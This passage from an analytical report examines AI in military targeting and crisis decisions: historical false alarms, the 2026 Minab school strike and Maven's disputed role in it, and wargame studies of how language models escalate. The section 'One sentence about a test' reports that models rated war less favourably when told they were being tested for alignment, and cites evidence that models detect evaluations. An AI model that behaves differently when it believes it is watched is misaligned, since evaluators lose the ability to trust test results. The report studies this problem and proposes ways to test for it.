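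The theory in the previous section helps separate what Petrov knew from what he guessed. Five reports from one satellite system were a single piece of evidence, because one misleading pattern of light could have produced them all. His argument about the number of missiles relied on an assumption about American strategy. The assumption was good, but it would have been wrong if American planners had chosen to blind the Soviet command with a few missiles first. Tension was also high after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and an officer who began the night expecting war might reasonably have given the same warnings more weight.

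The evidence for this case is weaker than for the American ones. It comes mainly from Petrov's own interviews and the memoirs of his superior, General Yury Votintsev, which appeared in the 1990s, rather than from a published inquiry. Popular accounts often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The Russian mission to the United Nations disputed that in 2006, saying that a Soviet decision to launch would have required confirmation from several systems. The mission had an interest in making the Soviet system look safe, but Petrov was not the last person in the chain of command.

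These three alarms also come from a biased sample, because if officers had believed a false warning and a leader had acted on it, there might be no archive left to study. The three cases show that checking can work, but they are weak evidence of how often it would.

### A correct radar track, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, the US Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation, and the Pentagon published a censored version of the report that August. His team examined the Aegis tapes, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and broadcasting a civilian code. But crew members had told the captain that it was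 an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship.

The crew tried to identify the aircraft. One sailor had left his equipment set to Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared, so it picked up a military identification code, probably from another aircraft on the ground there. Another sailor looked in an airline timetable but did not find the flight, which had left 27 minutes late. The ship radioed warnings, some on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive, and got no reply. Someone called out that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after he learned of a possible threat.

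Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Jervis had described something similar twenty years earlier. The crew expected an air attack. They had heard that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and the year before, two missiles from an Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the USS *Stark*. They interpreted an ambiguous aircraft as the attacker they expected, and then misreported a number even though it was clear.

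The display made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain showed an aircraft's position but not its altitude. Sailors had to read the altitude from smaller displays and work out for themselves whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended adding altitude to the large screens. Aegis tracked aircraft reliably, but the combination of Aegis, its screens and a frightened crew was unreliable, and a test of the radar alone would not have revealed this. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat, but this did not prevent the missile launch.

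### What Maven does, and where Claude fits

In the 2026 war on Iran, the US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which puts radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other data on one map, so users don't have to read several displays at once. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that it replaced "eight or nine systems" (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). A commander can pick a target on the screen, see which unit is best placed to hit it and with what weapon, and send the order from the same program.

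Maven grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 effort to find objects in drone video. Google worked on it until 2018, when employees' objections led the company to withdraw, and Palantir took over. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes today's version as a collection of parts that mainly propose targets, match them with munitions, and assess the damage after a strike. Much of this depends on kinds of AI that predate large language models, such as models that recognise objects in satellite pictures.

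Palantir added Anthropic's Claude to Maven in late 2024. Published accounts differ on how much Claude did in the campaign against Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare likewise writes that the combined system can list targets by type and rank them by importance. Defense One, drawing on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, describes a smaller role, in which Claude does not recommend targets directly but serves as an interface that helps the other components work together. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Claude scans and summarises documents.

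These descriptions can all be partly true. If an officer asks for the most important missile batteries near a port, older software may supply the candidates while Claude interprets the request, summarises the files and ranks the results. It would then be fair to say both that Claude "prioritised" the targets and that it chose none of them. But summarising and ranking can change a decision, as in the hypothetical report about the launchers. Public evidence doesn't show how many of the 1,000 targets Claude affected, or how.

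### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, an American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, an article on the website of Argentina's national defence university (UNDEF), identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. Press reports in the AI Incident Database's entry for *Incident 1492* describe at least two hits on the building.

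Sources differ on how many people died and on which groups they count. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 people. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175 died, most of them young children. UNDEF attributes a total of at least 168 to UN and Iranian officials, with more than 100 of the dead under the age of 12. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that at least 165 civilians had died. Senator Schiff's office (2026) cited reports of roughly 175 dead, including about 120 children. Because 168 appears as both a count of children and a total, one of these accounts may have confused the two.

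Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war, spent months collecting the victims' names and ages from public sources. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of schoolchildren killed at more than 100, which is the best-documented figure and a minimum.

Anyone who looked could have found the school. It stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, and its building had once been inside the base. According to UNDEF, Amnesty International's analysis of satellite pictures showed that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, and Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media. Albergotti adds that the satellite pictures showed a separate entrance and that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. The wall and the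 website were at least two independent kinds of evidence, though the wall alone would not prove that the building was a school, since bases have internal walls too.

### An old entry that nobody corrected

WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the preliminary finding, who said CENTCOM aimed at coordinates from outdated data provided by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The data still listed the building as part of the base. The entry was genuine, had not been tampered with, and had once been correct. A provenance check would have correctly traced it to the DIA. Information integrity also requires checking whether a record is still true, and that check was missing here.

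A letter from Senator Kaine's office cites public reporting that an analyst questioned the description of the building as early as 2019. The military nevertheless kept "revalidating" the school as a legitimate target. If each revalidation started from the existing entry, repeating the process would add no new evidence that the entry was correct. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst's note was missed and that the DIA's target databases had technical flaws, with the move from an old system, MIDB, to its replacement, MARS, running late.

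Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed notices in critical databases warning that the intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The sources are anonymous and the Pentagon has not published the notices, so the claim could be incomplete. If it is right, Minab resembles the *Vincennes* more than the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because the system displayed a reason to hold back and people with authority overrode it.

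Minab differs from the earlier cases mainly in how much time was available. Petrov had minutes to decide, and the captain of the *Vincennes* had less than four. The United States chose the day this war began, and the school building could not move. Checking one target against recent satellite pictures and a web search might take half an hour, though that is a guess and some targets would take far longer. At that rate, fifty analysts could check 1,000 targets in one ten-hour shift. No enemy attack forced commanders to skip the check on the first day's fixed targets.

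Outdated target data has caused such errors before. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after intelligence databases had not recorded the embassy's move. According to TRT World, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress afterwards that database maintenance was a basic element of intelligence work and had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

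### The argument over AI's part

Many people blamed AI within days of the strike, but Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, blamed the people who compile and review target lists. They said the base was a "deliberate target", meaning one selected in advance, and had probably been on a list the US military built up over decades. People would have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If a reviewer had noticed something odd, they would commonly have had image-recognition software compare old and new satellite pictures. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked for that comparison. The article adds that the military now uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, rather than known, fixed ones such as a school building.

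Officials similarly told the New York Times in March that the error was probably human and unlikely to have come from new technology. Lawfare also blames the Pentagon's process for selecting targets, whether or not it included AI.

In Klare's account of CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, the school was on an "AI-generated target list" that lacked adequate human supervision. This is hard to reconcile with a list that people compiled over decades, unless Maven produced the first day's list by selecting from the older one. In that case, both descriptions would be accurate, and the software would have carried over the old mistake and added a new ranking. Klare still considers it unclear whether AI played a role, which is a fair reading of the evidence.

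Defense One makes a broader case against the technology, arguing that Maven let the military move from proposing targets to selecting them faster than people could validate each step. AI would then be a cause even if no model ever processed the school's file, because the pace it allowed would have left reviewers too little time. The argument is plausible and fits the reported rush, but it is unproven. Commanders can rush without AI, and the bad entry had gone uncorrected for about a decade when there was no rush. The speed of the campaign also cannot explain why nobody acted on the analyst's concern in 2019.

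AI might have prevented the strike. Albergotti notes that an internet search could have revealed the school, and The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag mismatches for a person to review. A language model with web access could do much of this cheaply for thousands of targets. But this would work only if someone were required to act on the flags, and commanders reportedly already had flags in the Minab case.

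The evidence so far supports stale data and poor human review as the direct causes, with the speed of AI-assisted planning as a possible contributor. It leaves open whether Claude ranked or summarised a list that included the school, but does not show that Claude recommended it. The AI Incident Database lists Maven and Claude only as "alleged" implicated systems, yet the automatic classification on the same page gives AI as the main cause. Anyone using that field to count AI accidents would include this case even though AI's role is unresolved.

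Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a bill that would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This rule would have applied to the school only if Maven, rather than people, had put it on the list. Even then, a commander could have used the DIA's database as the non-AI source and received the same wrong information.

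### Investigations and secrecy

No final official account of the strike had appeared by mid-October 2026. The only official findings known publicly are preliminary and came from anonymous officials. On 11 March a US official and a person familiar with the targeting confirmed to The Washington Post (2026) that the initial inquiry pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error on the target list. The next day, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Pentagon assigned the formal investigation to a general from outside CENTCOM, who reportedly submitted a report in April.

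Cohen's sources said that within a week of the strike the military had completed the first two stages of its usual damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible. The third stage, in which DIA analysts normally review all the relevant intelligence, had still not begun in early July, and the sources called that unprecedented for a strike of this importance. CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see the investigators' interviews, though commanders still bombing Iran could have used the interviews to avoid repeating the mistake. A US official, however, told Cohen that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the delay came from failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

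The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. President Trump first blamed Iran, later said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, and in July doubted there could be a conclusive report. He also suggested, without evidence, that pictures of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated". Fakes did circulate during the war, which makes it easier to dismiss genuine pictures as fake.

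Congress has pressed for the report without success. A letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026) asked for the full investigation and an unclassified version by 20 July. Senators also added a clause to the annual defence bill that would withhold much of defence secretary Pete Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon hands over the report, according to WOKV. On 15 October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to hold it back until after the November elections. The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in May that the department had systematically failed to carry out its rules for reducing civilian harm, according to ScheerPost's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026).

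Public hearings have not supplied the missing information. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under human control. This appears to be the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Its five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a smaller institute and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a company that supplies it, so the hearing could examine arguments about human approval but could not establish what reviewers saw before the strike. According to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee,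 told reporters earlier in the war that he did not know enough about how the Pentagon used AI to say whether a person always approved strikes, and that he was not looking for that level of detail.

The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic after a dispute over limits on Claude's use, and in May it cleared a wider group of companies for its most secret networks. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon did not expand its capacity to evaluate models accordingly. If the report does explain what Claude did in February, it may describe an arrangement that no longer exists.

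### One known error among 13,000 strikes

One school among the 13,000 targets that the United States hit in the first 38 days does not show that the system was extremely accurate, because other mistakes may not have been discovered. Minab became known because the dead were children and the building had a public history. A strike on an empty warehouse that the database wrongly listed as a missile store would probably go unnoticed. In April the White House claimed that all 13,000 were legitimate military targets, even though reporters had documented the destruction of civilian sites. The public evidence is not enough to distinguish an error rate of 0.1%, which would mean 13 wrong targets, from a rate of 1%, which would mean 130.

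To calculate an error rate, investigators would have to draw a random sample of the strikes, establish what each target really was, and record whether AI had proposed it. To find out whether Maven made errors more or less common, they would also need a similar set of targets that planners chose without it. The Pentagon holds the records needed for at least part of this work.

Even the Pentagon could not do the same for strategic decisions, because they are rare and do not repeat. The false AI-assisted report in spring 2026 concerned a Chinese ship's cargo, which officials could check by searching the hold. They would have had no such physical evidence to check a report about what China's leaders intended.

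## Tests on models: what they advise in simulated crises and whether they repeat it

Real strategic decisions are too rare for researchers to calculate an error rate, so they test language models on invented ones. Most of these tests are based on wargames, in which players act as governments or commanders, make decisions in turns and face the consequences. A model can play the same crisis hundreds of times, which no group of officials could, so researchers can measure how far it moves towards war and whether it goes as far each time.

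### The first experiments, in 2024

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early test, which Elbaum and Panter describe in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). In each run, one model played all eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country picked from 27 actions ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Rivera's team tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, in games that started from calm, an invasion or a cyber-attack.

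All five models escalated at first, whatever the starting scenario. The researchers could not predict the pattern of escalation, and in rare cases a simulated country used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was a raw version of GPT-4 that had not gone through the later stage of training, which rewards answers that people rate highly.

Rivera's test had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people. In the study, 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, played through a simulated crisis between American warships and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then played the same game, with one model writing the whole discussion of an imaginary team. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8.

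The differences between the experts and the models were more worrying than their overlap suggests. Both groups received three priorities from the president, the third of which was to avoid escalating the crisis. In runs where Lamparth and colleagues removed these priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels less often. The priorities had made it more violent despite calling for restraint, perhaps because the first was to protect American lives.

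The members of the imaginary teams also hardly ever disagreed. They made short statements and supported one another, even when the researchers told the model that the players had to argue. Describing the players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their behavior. A staff that used such a model to simulate a cautious adviser and a bold one would have received much the same advice from both.

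*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of students in four training exercises. In the first round, each model made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, after events had moved on, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. A model that resembles human players at the start of a crisis may therefore not resemble them later. The fall does not mean that the models got worse, because the students' choices are not a standard of good judgement.

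The same study suggests that judging a model by its explanations can be misleading. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability, cooperation and reducing risk, yet the severity of those choices rose significantly from the first round to the second for all six models.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

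On each turn, a model first wrote an assessment of the crisis, its opponent's honesty and its own ability to judge them. It then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it chose a public signal announcing what it would do and a private action that did not have to match it. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to act on its prediction.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender, through protests, sanctions and conventional attacks, to nuclear threats, limited nuclear strikes and full-scale nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number for scoring but showed the models only the descriptions. He also built in accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level option, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the software would replace it with one up to three steps higher, and only the side that had the accident would know.

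None of the models ever chose one of the eight options that conceded something to the other side. Their mildest choice, made about 7% of the time, was to send all forces back to where they had started. The other side reduced its own level of force after only four of the 28 choices at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike.

GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when games had a deadline. In games without one, it lost all four contests against the other models and reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in one appearance out of six. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it won six of eight and reached that level every time. In one of these, mineral deposits would go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, launched a limited nuclear strike because it reasoned that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", and won.

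The games with deadlines also had different stories, some more threatening, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Either way, a defence ministry considering buying GPT-5.2 would have concluded that it was cautious, perhaps too cautious, if it had tested the model only in games without deadlines.

The models' predictions matter as much as their choices, because planners are more likely to ask a model what the enemy will do than to let it decide what to do. Claude's forecasts fell within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini. That standard is loose for conventional conflict, where 50 points separate a return to peacetime positions from raids across the border.

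Some of the models' worst errors came when the stakes were highest. Late in one game, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back, even though Gemini's own output included the possibility that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats were hiding preparations for a real strike. GPT-5.2 then attacked with nuclear weapons. Gemini had interpreted the warning signs to fit its existing view of its opponent, as Jervis found that human leaders do.

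### What the 95% refers to

Payne reports the study's most quoted figure, 95%, for two different results. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 20 of 21 games (95%), and at least one side crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 20 of 21 games. Press accounts differ on which result they emphasise. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), ties the figure to threats and displays, while the headline of Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* refers to actual strikes.

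He also writes that tactical use was "less common" than signalling. This seems to be a contradiction because he sometimes counts games and sometimes players. By his percentages for each model, 41 of the 42 players in the 21 games signalled and 32 crossed the tactical threshold, but a game counted towards the 95% if even one player crossed it. In the only game where neither player did, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond signalling.

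Even 95% may overstate the share of games in which nuclear weapons were fired. Payne appears to include every choice at or above the step for a limited nuclear strike. A threat to destroy the enemy's cities is higher on the ladder than such a strike, so a game that reached only the threat would count even though no weapon was fired.

Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose opening briefing warned that the enemy was about to strike first. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions, a final warning and a set of tactical strikes, and a simulated accident turned each into full-scale war.

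### How much of this comes from the rules

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game outright. The first use of a nuclear weapon by either side made later threats against cities count for more. Two games ended with a winning nuclear strike exactly on the deadline. A real leader who launched such a strike would still face fallout, famine and retaliation.

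The briefings also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, Payne told the models that survival required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent was ready. In another, he warned that backing down would make allies defect. A model that followed such instructions closely would look warlike, regardless of what it might recommend to a real president.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. League and Dawson, of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The players set their own aims and could write any move instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, and did so again when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the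 dispute on its own terms.

In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) look to training data to explain why models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials discuss their doubts in private, where no developer can collect them. Much less has been written about how to end a nuclear war early or how to accept a defeat.

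Each explanation fits part of the evidence. The rules alone don't explain the results, because the three models played differently under the same rules, and the reading alone doesn't explain why a single new instruction changed League and Dawson's players so sharply. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's games, theirs also let players choose their moves freely and set them no goals, and they say they do not know which difference mattered. They propose testing this with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying the two features separately, which would need few resources.

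The answer matters for military use because staffs give their models goals. An officer who asks for "options to restore deterrence by Friday" has given the model an objective and a deadline, the two conditions that preceded the sharpest escalation in these games.

### The same question, five times

A wargame of many turns is a poor way to measure consistency, because one different choice early on changes everything that follows. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, used single questions instead. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Changing the country and adding sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, giving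 about 380,000 answers.

Each escalation prompt offered five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. The share of answers choosing one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM). Nearly all of these were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude never did.

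That seems to clash with Payne's 95%, especially since GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the difference comes from the number of opportunities to strike. Payne's games had two players and lasted about 16 turns on average, which gives about 32 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of all games would include at least one (1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48). The rules, the deadlines or the opponent's provocations could explain the remaining gap. A low rate for single answers is therefore less reassuring if a staff consults the model many times in a long crisis.

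The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers all matched for only 43% of escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For 11%, its answers included both a nuclear option and no escalation.

By these figures, two officers who each put the same question to the same model once would get different recommendations at least 29% of the time on average (0.24 × 0.4 + 0.33 × 0.6). Exactly four of the five answers matched for 24% of prompts, which means 4 of the 10 possible pairs of answers differed. Fewer matched for 33% of prompts, and in those cases at least 6 of the 10 pairs differed. Some of the differences would be small, such as between threatening conventional force and using it, and others would be very large.

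Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time and left the models' normal randomness switched on, so the disagreement reflects both. They found only a slight preference for particular positions in the escalation list, which suggests that order explains little of the disagreement. They did not put the questions to people, so it is unknown whether 43% is worse than a human staff would manage. Experts disagree about nuclear crises too, and the same expert might answer differently a month later.

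Disagreement between runs can be useful if someone sees it. A staff could ask the model the same question 50 times and report that it recommended a nuclear threat in 12 runs, which would be more honest than presenting one confident paragraph. An officer using an ordinary chat window sees only one answer and cannot tell that the next would have been different. For DeepSeek, 78% of nuclear answers came from prompts that it answered without a nuclear option in at least one other run.

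Repeating a test cannot reveal a bias that is present every time. League and Dawson compare this to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale. A consistent model is also not necessarily a safe one. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

Shrivastava and colleagues, in research that Jensen and colleagues cite, found that rewording a question in a military crisis simulation, or just running it again, changed models' decisions. This matters because different officers will phrase the same question differently.

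Similar problems appear in tests whose questions, unlike these, have right answers, so the scenarios may not be the only cause of the inconsistency. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing a question's format, but not its meaning, could greatly change a model's accuracy. They also cite a finding that reordering the options of a multiple-choice question changes models' answers, because models tend to choose options in certain positions. A score from one version of a test can therefore hide unreliability, even when the right answers are undisputed.

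### Changing the country, and raising the stakes

Jensen and colleagues also put different countries into otherwise identical scenarios. Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31% of recommendations to North Korea, 20% to Pakistan and about 10% to the United States. Seven models recommended them most often to North Korea, while Claude recommended them more often to France and Pakistan.

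Some of this may be good advice. Pakistan openly threatens early nuclear use to deter India's larger army, and China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. In a sample the researchers read, a quarter of the answers written for China mentioned that promise. But the researchers had no neutral standard for separating knowledge of a country's doctrine from prejudice about it.

A planner in Washington would more often ask what North Korea will do than what it should do, but the benchmark did not test predictions. If models show the same tendency when they predict, their assessment of a North Korean exercise would start from a high probability of nuclear threats. A leader who then added their own fear of North Korea would count the same expectation twice.

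An earlier benchmark from CSIS produced a different ranking of countries. According to Elbaum and Panter's summary, seven models answered questions about 400 situations involving escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and they were most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. Both results can be right, since the earlier study tested other models and was not specifically about nuclear weapons. Still, a buyer who had read only one of the studies would expect the opposite bias from a buyer who had read only the other.

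Raising the stakes had less effect than changing the country. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. Nuclear options rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and did not change significantly for the other five. Mentioning a tactical strike instead had a significant effect only on DeepSeek. Most models were therefore fairly resistant to alarming language in a single question. Payne saw much larger shifts, possibly because his briefings kept up such pressure for a whole game and attached a reward to it.

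### One sentence about a test

All these studies assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Chupilkin (2026) checked this assumption in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*. He asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a full-scale war. Each scenario forecast the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost, each as either high or low. Every model rated each of the 32 possible combinations ten times.

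He then repeated the whole test with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start. Average willingness to start the war fell from 20.72 to 7.29 points. It fell for all 20 models, from a drop of 5 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, whose average went almost to zero.

The sentence also changed which facts influenced the models most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12, mainly because success and public support lost influence. Across all the models, Chupilkin found no clear increase in the relative weight of civilian deaths, while military deaths and economic cost counted for less.

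When a defence ministry tests a model before buying it, prompts that make the test obvious can lower the model's score. The ministry can't correct for this by adding 13 points to every score, because the drop differs fivefold between models. The facts that drive the answers also change, which no correction to the score would reveal. The ministry might conclude from its tests that a model's advice depends mostly on civilian deaths, then install it and get advice that depends mostly on the chance of winning.

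A model might instead have treated the sentence as an instruction to be humane, since it mentions human values as well as a test. Chupilkin acknowledges that he cannot separate the two explanations, and he does not claim that any model was deceiving him. Testers also rarely tell a model so directly that it is being evaluated. However, he cites earlier research in which models could tell from a prompt's features whether it resembled an evaluation, so leaving the sentence out may not be enough to hide the test. Testers can get more accurate results by copying real staff requests, running them with and without signs of a test, and continuing to check samples of the model's work after it enters service.

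### Making models more cautious

Elbaum and Panter, of the Council on Foreign Relations, used a rebuilt version of Rivera's game to test whether planners could make a model less warlike by adding one sentence. They chose Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. Actions scored from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack. The average score with normal settings was 6.37.

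One measure was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each word is. Lowering it to almost zero cut the average score by 48%. Another measure was to make the model write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted. This took fewer than 50 extra words, cut the average score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

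Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict models in national security are premature. Their results show that alarming behaviour in one set-up need not be permanent. But they tested one model from one peaceful starting point, with ten runs for each measure, and tension rose over the 14 days even with the best prompt. And if 50 words can make a model much calmer, a similar addition by a hawkish official or an intruder might make it much more aggressive.

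Lowering the temperature could also mislead by hiding inconsistency. With almost no randomness, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, even if a slightly different answer was almost as probable. The officer sees consistent answers, although a small change in the wording of the question might still change them.

A lower escalation score does not necessarily mean better advice, and Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims. An exercise at George Mason University in December 2023 shows why this distinction matters. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) reports that a human team and GPT-4 separately played the senior American officials handling a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, while a third group played China and responded to each in turn.

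GPT-4 was clearly more cautious than the human players. It proposed high-level talks and defensive steps, while they threatened force, launched cyber-attacks and sent escorts through a Chinese blockade. China backed down when it faced the human players, but when it faced GPT-4 it decided to attack the Taiwanese islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion. Jaffer and Jones think GPT-4's evident avoidance of confrontation encouraged the China team.

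This was one game, and Americans played China without being fully separated from the human team's discussions, so it cannot show that caution causes invasions. But in Payne's games without a deadline, opponents also exploited GPT-5.2's restraint once it became predictable. The threshold formula from the theory section accounts for this because it includes the harm from failing to act. A test that treats every forceful answer as a mistake would give a good score to a model that always advises leaders to give way.

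The exercise also produced the best evidence in this group for using a model as an assistant. GPT-4 suggested plans for evacuation, humanitarian aid and countering Chinese propaganda that the human participants had not considered. The participants said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas if a member of staff or an AI assistant had raised them. But GPT-4 did not respond to some direct questions, and it kept its initial priorities while the participants changed theirs as the crisis developed.

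### Playing a leader and briefing one

In most of these experiments the model plays the leader, but armed forces say they want models as assistants, whose recommendations a person can reject. The nuclear benchmark is closer to real use because the model advises a named country, though it must still choose from a short list. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time. In those cases they mostly proposed combining the listed options or attaching conditions to them, as a good adviser often would.

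None of the tests measures how well models synthesise reports. The models received a clear description of the crisis, without duplicated sources, omitted expressions of uncertainty or forged cables. A model that never recommends a nuclear threat could still misreport a military exercise as an attack, while one that plays an aggressive leader might summarise a file accurately. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same set of contradictory reports several times, changing only the country, the deadline or the goal, and checking whether its account of the facts changes.

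The results also come from specific versions of specific models. A military system adds its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues advise testing each complete system separately because it may behave differently from the model alone. Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models soon, and wrote in February that some of the follow-up work was already under way. Chupilkin's 20 models include later ones, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. But they only rated their willingness to start a war, without an opponent or a time limit, so their answers cannot show whether a newer model would still turn to nuclear weapons as a deadline approached.

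## Experiments on people: how officers and officials use machine advice

A model's bad advice does harm only if somebody acts on it. An officer whose model mistakes an exercise for an attack could reject the warning or accept it despite contrary evidence in the file. Watching officers at work is not enough to find out which they tend to do, because an officer who agrees with the model may have followed it or reached the same answer alone.

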